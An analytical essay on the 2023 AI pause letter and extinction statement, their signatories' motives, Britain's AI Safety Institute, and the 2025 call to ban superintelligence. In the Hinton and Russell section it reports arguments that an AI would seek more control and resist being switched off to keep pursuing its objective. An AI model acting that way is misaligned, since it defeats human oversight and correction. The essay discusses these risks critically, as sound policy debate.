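In April 2023 the Financial Times published Hogarth's essay "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". He used "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligence that could develop by itself and transform the world. He argued that a handful of private companies were racing to build it without democratic oversight, and that far too few of their researchers worked on making it safe. He wrote that he had signed the pause letter as a first step towards slowing the race, which confirms that his signature on the early copy of FLI's list was genuine.

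Hogarth proposed going well beyond a pause. Governments would confine research on the most powerful systems to a secure, isolated facility, which he called "the Island", and forbid private companies to attempt it elsewhere. Companies could still build AI for narrower purposes. He disclosed that he held a small stake in Anthropic and said he would no longer invest in companies that added to the race.

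The British government took a different view that spring. On 29 March, as the pause letter was making headlines, it published a white paper that promised light-touch regulation and no new AI regulator. In late April it announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, partly to help Britain compete. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, and their joint statement mentioned existential threats. When the extinction statement appeared six days later, Sunak assured the public that the government was looking at the issue very carefully. In June he made Hogarth chair of the taskforce.

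The taskforce already had its money when the extinction statement came out, but the statement may have helped to decide its purpose. Hogarth agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models, and turned the taskforce towards the risks of the most advanced systems. When he started, the department employed only one full-time researcher in the field. In November 2023 Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. Hogarth was still its chair when ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025.

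Other signatories of the extinction statement joined him, bringing experience that the civil service lacked. Jade Leung, who had signed as governance lead at OpenAI, became the institute's chief technology officer and, in 2025, also the prime minister's AI adviser. Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind, became the institute's chief scientist.

The institute has tested leading models before their release and published its testing software for others to use, which is a real achievement for a body that barely existed in the summer of 2023. But it is far from the Island. Hogarth had wanted to take the most dangerous research out of private hands, and he instead helped the state examine what private companies had built. The government set up the institute without legal power to stop a laboratory from training or releasing a model, so its early access to models depended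 on the companies' agreement.

### Could a six-month pause have worked?

Others shared Hassabis's view that a voluntary pause would restrain only those who agreed to it. A laboratory that stopped while its rivals continued would lose ground to less cautious companies. Mollman (2023) reported that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, would not commit to a pause and saw a problem with companies acting collectively. According to Tallinn, Pichai welcomed the discussion but thought governments would have to intervene.

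Tallinn gave several replies on The Cognitive Revolution. He said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were then the only leading companies, so a pause needed few participants. He also said that China was not racing as hard as the American laboratories were racing each other, and that its government was unlikely to let a company release an uncontrollable system at home. His reply about China was reasonable in April 2023 but would be much weaker today, because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have since become serious competitors. Tallinn himself said at the time that within about two years the world would need international agreements on computing power like those on nuclear material.

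He also defended the six-month length of the pause, which the drafters had included, removed and finally restored. He argued that if laboratories refused an indefinite pause, people could still say they would have accepted a shorter one. Nobody could say that if the laboratories refused to stop for six months, and a successful pause would show that stopping was possible.

On Manifold in 2026, Tallinn described the aim differently, saying that FLI had included the deadline partly to make it obvious that no pause was feasible without government intervention. This explanation fits the letter's later failure rather neatly. In April 2023 he had still put the chance of the letter bringing about a pause in double digits, so he did not see it merely as a demonstration. But even in his earlier argument, he allowed that a refusal might be useful.

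AI companies quickly rejected the pause. Albergotti (2023) reported in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* that companies and consumers had only accelerated their adoption of AI by September. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4. In July, Anthropic and Meta released new models, and Elon Musk, the pause letter's most famous signatory, launched his own AI laboratory, xAI. A leaked Anthropic fundraising document reportedly described plans for a model that would cost a billion dollars to train. Tallinn would not confirm the report, but said that if it was accurate, the race between American companies was "going to get us killed".

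OpenAI was a partial exception. Sam Altman said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, and no laboratory released a clearly stronger model than GPT-4 in those six months. But OpenAI had not agreed to a pause, and its competitors used the time to catch up. Critics had predicted this would happen if one company stopped alone.

Those months show that a request was not enough, but they are much weaker evidence against a government-enforced pause, which Tallinn, Leahy and Hogarth all came to favour. Tallinn told Semafor that the best thing governments could do was cap the computing power used to train new models.

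The cap is difficult to set, and FLI had left its level open. Dina reports that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. Outside estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10²⁵, so most of these far more capable models used at most about five times as much. A cap of 10²⁶ would have allowed them. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap as training methods improved, and each reduction would bring more companies under the law.

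## Why did senior academics and a former president sign?

Jaan Tallinn founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) with the astrophysicist Martin Rees and the philosopher Huw Price. Neither Rees nor Price had an AI company to promote, and nor did most of the academics and former officials who signed, so it is hard to dismiss their warnings as advertising. They did have some stake in the issue, since a centre that studies existential risk relies on donors who think the risk is real. Their fears also differed, and Rees's main worry had little to do with superintelligence.

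### Martin Rees

Rees was Astronomer Royal and a member of the House of Lords when he signed the extinction statement. He told the Mail, in remarks quoted by the broadcaster John Humphrys in a column for the pollster YouGov, that he worried less about a "super-intelligent 'takeover'" than about people relying too much on large, interconnected systems. Hidden bugs could make such systems malfunction, and engineers might find them hard to repair. A large-scale failure of a power grid or the internet could "cascade into catastrophic societal breakdown". A long blackout, for example, would stop the water pumps, payments and telephones that people need to restore power.

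Rees's fear of a long power failure is an odd reason to sign a statement about extinction. A country without power for months might lose millions of people, but it is hard to see how that would kill everyone on Earth. His fear fits better with the second half of the statement, which mentions pandemics and nuclear war, because those could also wreck civilisation and leave survivors.

Rees had been thinking along these lines for twenty years. In his 2003 book *Our Final Century*, he gave our present civilisation a 50% chance of surviving past 2100. CSER's introduction to an interview with him applies those odds to human beings, but civilisation could collapse without the species dying out.

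Rees said he worried less about an AI takeover, though he did not dismiss it. The danger he described grows as people hand more work to AI, including AI much weaker than GPT-4, so a six-month halt in training would have done little to reduce it. That may or may not be why his name is missing from the early copy of the pause letter.

### The heads of institutes

Price has written that the idea for CSER began in a taxi in Copenhagen in 2011. According to Price, Tallinn told him that in his pessimistic moments he thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from cancer or heart disease. Price was struck that somebody with Tallinn's knowledge of software could think so.

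Price (2023) set out his reasoning in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, a few months after signing both texts. He argued that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He thought that well-qualified commentators on AI were neglecting this rule, which is routine in aviation. One way to quantify this is to multiply a disaster's probability by the number of deaths it would cause. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people comes to eight million expected deaths, more than most certain disasters would cause.

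This rule improves on Lila Ibrahim's remark that the odds of extinction are "not zero", because it explains why even low odds could matter. But on its own, it would let anyone demand attention for a far-fetched disaster by describing a big enough one, so Price still needs evidence that the probability isn't tiny.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh also signed both texts, and his published work is a good guide to his general view. In a 2019 article with Stephen Cave, he argued that researchers had wrongly split into one camp that studies AI's present harms and another that studies its long-term dangers. Present and long-term risks share some problems, such as systems whose decisions nobody can explain, and the rules governments make for today's AI will influence what they can do about later systems. The pause letter would naturally appeal to someone with this view, since it warned of propaganda and job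 losses as well as the loss of control of civilisation.

In September 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh and Price signed a call for governments to agree on AI "red lines", meaning uses and behaviours of AI that no country would allow. The call's organisers suggested examples, such as helping to design biological weapons, but left the choice to governments. *Individual Signatories* lists Ó hÉigeartaigh as a Cambridge professor and associate director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and Price as an emeritus professor.

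Eva Vivalt and Angus Mercer signed the extinction statement as heads of their organisations, and the list of signatories gives their posts but not their reasons. Vivalt, an economist known for her research on foreign aid and cash transfers, directed Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which closed in 2025. Several philosophers associated with the institute argued that extinction is uniquely bad because it also prevents every later generation from existing. On this view, even a small reduction in the risk could be worth more than a large benefit to people alive today. The argument depends on how much weight one gives to people who may never exist, and on whether anyone can tell that an action has reduced the risk. Vivalt may not accept it, since directing a research institute does not require agreeing with its philosophers.

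Mercer's position is clearer. He was chief executive of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that advises the British government on extreme risks. *Future Proof*, a report he co-wrote in 2021, urged the government to prepare for disasters involving AI and engineered diseases, so his signature two years later was consistent with what his organisation was already telling ministers.

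### Kersti Kaljulaid and other public figures

Kersti Kaljulaid, president of Estonia from 2016 to 2021, was the UN secretary-general's global advocate for the health of women and children when she signed the extinction statement. Her signature gave the statement some political weight, but since she had left office, it did not commit Estonia to anything. The Center for AI Safety named her as a notable signatory in its press release, but neither the release nor the list of signatories includes her reason for signing. Tallinn, a fellow Estonian, may have recruited her, but this is only a guess.

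Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, had worked for years on the kind of risk the statement compares AI to. Roberto Baldoni had resigned as head of Italy's cybersecurity agency in March 2023. His name appears on the center's October 2024 list but not in the same place on a copy from 31 May 2023, so he probably signed after that date.

No one appears on the Center for AI Safety's 2024 list as the serving head of a British or European ministry or regulator. Two heads of publicly funded research centres, Carles Sierra and Mateo Valero, signed the pause letter, but neither could have ordered a company to stop training a model.

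Several members of the House of Lords signed the extinction statement. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, is on the 31 May copy of the Center for AI Safety's list, and The Herald reported his support. By October 2024 his name no longer appeared in the same place, but he may not have withdrawn, because the center's page hides some names until a visitor asks for more. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* also lists him among the parliamentarians who want binding British rules for the most powerful AI.

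Lord Fairfax and Lord Strathcarron are on the 2024 list too. Fairfax secured a Lords debate on AI risks in January 2026, where Lord Goldsmith quoted the extinction statement and said "we would be mad to ignore" the dangers, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026). Goldsmith relied on the signatories' standing, mentioning their Nobel Prizes and Turing Awards. The Center for AI Safety had hoped people would use the statement this way, but the signatories have very different fears, and a legislator can't work out from their eminence which ones to act on.

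### Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell

Russell, who signed both texts, had been warning about advanced AI for almost a decade by 2023. Hinton, who signed only the extinction statement, changed his mind that spring.

Hinton gave two reasons for not signing the pause letter. He told The New York Times that he hadn't wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had left his job, which he did around the beginning of May. He told CNN that if Americans stopped working on AI, people in China would carry on, and that it would be hard to verify who had stopped. The second reason explains his decision better, because the letter was still open for signature after he left Google. It is similar to Demis Hassabis's objection that a pause would need the whole world to take part.

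A comparison between brains and digital computers had changed Hinton's mind about the danger. He had spent decades trying to make artificial neural networks more like the brain because he assumed the brain learned better. In 2023 he began to doubt this. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and he estimated that the best language models had at most a trillion, yet they contained far more knowledge than any person has. He concluded that backpropagation, the training method he had helped popularize, might be better than whatever the brain uses. Backpropagation measures a network's error and adjusts each connection according to how much it contributed to that error.

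Digital models can also share what they learn faster than people, who have to use speech or writing. Developers can run thousands of identical copies of a model, let each copy learn from different data, and combine the changes so that every copy has learned all of it. Hinton had expected AI to overtake people in 30 to 50 years or more, but he now thought it might happen much sooner.

Hinton's comparison of brains and computers is a good argument that AI could become more capable than people, but it doesn't explain why AI would harm them. Hinton gave two reasons. According to Humphrys, Hinton feared that "bad actors" would use AI to hurt others. He also thought that an AI able to set its own intermediate goals would soon find that having more control helps with almost any task. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, disagreed and put the likelihood of annihilation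 "close to zero". LeCun thinks engineers can design an AI's goals so that it stays under control, and Hinton's comparison doesn't refute that.

Russell's argument is about goals and would apply whether or not backpropagation is better than the brain. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he pointed out that engineers usually give a machine a fixed objective and that people are bad at stating everything they care about. A very capable machine will then pursue the wrong objective effectively, and it will resist being switched off because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. Language models make the problem worse because their developers don't know what objectives the models have picked up in training.

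Russell concludes that AI developers should have to show that their systems are acceptably safe before selling them, as drug companies and aircraft makers must with their products. One objection is that nobody can yet show this for a large language model, so the rule would amount to a ban. Russell accepts that some systems would fail, but he thinks this is a fault in the systems and no reason to relax the rule.

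Deciding how much proof to require is harder. The pause letter, on which Russell had advised, demanded that systems be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". In a footnote, the Future of Life Institute claimed "ample legal precedent" for this and cited principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), under which AI should not "pose unreasonable safety risk". The OECD's test is much weaker because it allows reasonable risks, and its principles are not legally binding. They are therefore not a legal precedent for so high a standard, though Russell's case for putting the burden of proof on developers still holds.

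By 2024 Hinton had moved closer to Russell's position. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", a paper in Science that both men helped write, called on governments to require developers to show that their systems were safe (University of Oxford, 2024). Russell complained in the university's announcement that there were "more regulations on sandwich shops" than on AI companies. Hinton won a share of the Nobel Prize in Physics that October, and in December he put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 30 years at 10% to 20%.

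In August 2025 Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas that people would not be able to keep a much more intelligent AI submissive and should instead try to give it something like maternal instincts. He said the only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He admitted that he didn't know how to build such instincts. In January 2026 he told the BBC's Newsnight that he was very sad to have spent his life on a technology that was now so dangerous, while people did not take the dangers seriously enough.

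Russell kept lobbying governments. The campaign group PauseAI quotes him as telling members of the European Parliament in February 2026 that "eight out of ten top AI researchers" were convinced AGI would lead to a loss of control. If he meant 80% of leading researchers, this looks too high. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and the median answer for the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of control was around 5% to 10%, depending on the wording. He may have meant eight of the ten most eminent researchers, a narrower claim.

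### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many AI researchers thought the signatories were worrying about the wrong things. Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face said that society should focus on "very concrete harms", such as misinformation, rather than a hypothetical risk of annihilation. The linguist Emily Bender listed discrimination, surveillance, data theft and the exploitation of workers. Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues also objected to how FLI had used their paper, which it cited in the first footnote of the pause letter.

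Their objection is partly about time. Politicians can pass only so many laws, and officials preparing for a rogue superintelligence have less time to investigate biased hiring systems. The objection is also about who is responsible. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) argued that the greatest risks have historically come from the people who control a technology, not the technology itself. If that is right, a warning about what AI might do by itself benefits the companies that own it by drawing attention away from what they are doing.

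The usual reply is that societies can deal with both. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said it was a matter of "yes/and", not "either/or". The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* added that governing AI would mean addressing a range of problems and that the center hoped to build a broad coalition to do it. Before the Bletchley Park summit, Britain's four national academies likewise called, in the British Academy's *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*, for systems to mitigate both the immediate effects on people's lives and livelihoods and the longer-term concerns about existential risk.

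Societies might not deal with both existential risk and present harms even if they can, but the best evidence on public opinion favours the view that they can. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran three experiments with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States and published the results in 2025. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation, which still concerned them more.

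Governments have limited budgets and time, so work on extinction risk could displace work on present harms. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers both. It bans social scoring and some biometric surveillance, and it requires developers of the most capable models to assess large-scale risks. When British ministers gave the AI Security Institute its current name in 2025, they said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as weapons and cyber-attacks and would not focus on freedom of speech. But they also gave it work on fraud and child sexual abuse, which are present harms. The objection is therefore a fair warning about particular institutions, but it is a poor reason to ignore extinction risk.

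The objection also applies less to some signatories than to others. Rees feared that ordinary software would fail in systems people already depend on, and four years before he signed, Ó hÉigeartaigh had criticised the division between the two kinds of concern.

### Who signed the Statement on Superintelligence?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) released a third text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025. The statement called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. It went further than the pause letter because it had no end date, but it covered less, since companies could train models stronger than GPT-4 as long as they were not building superintelligence.

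At least four of the 17 people in the table of British and European leaders signed the call to ban the development of superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* names Hinton, Russell and Emad Mostaque, and DIGIT names Tallinn. Of the four, Hinton had changed his position the most. He had declined to support a six-month pause but now supported a prohibition that might never end.

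Hinton's earlier objection about China also applies to a prohibition, perhaps more strongly, because a country that secretly ignored it could gain a lead of much more than six months. The signature of Andrew Yao, China's first Turing Award winner, shows that some eminent Chinese scientists share the concern, but not that the Chinese government would agree to inspections.

Russell denied that the text was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release that FLI's website dates to March 2026, quotes him as calling it a proposal "to require adequate safety measures". He had wanted this burden of proof for years, but his description is too mild. The text contains the word "prohibition", and its second condition doesn't concern safety, so a superintelligence that every scientist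 considered safe would remain forbidden if the public didn't want it.

FLI did not say who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus, or how to measure public support. It published an American poll in which 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the existing lack of regulation. Max Tegmark concluded from the second figure that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because someone can want more regulation and still want their country to develop superintelligence first.

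The number of signatures is also uncertain. The statement's page showed 71,390 in July 2026, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, while another page on FLI's website gives 134,015. Both figures are well above the total FLI displays for the pause letter.

Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh's red lines are more modest than a ban on superintelligence, but governments may find them easier to enforce. An inspector can test whether a model will help design a biological weapon, whereas there is no agreed test for superintelligence. In September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Such bills seldom become law without the government's support.
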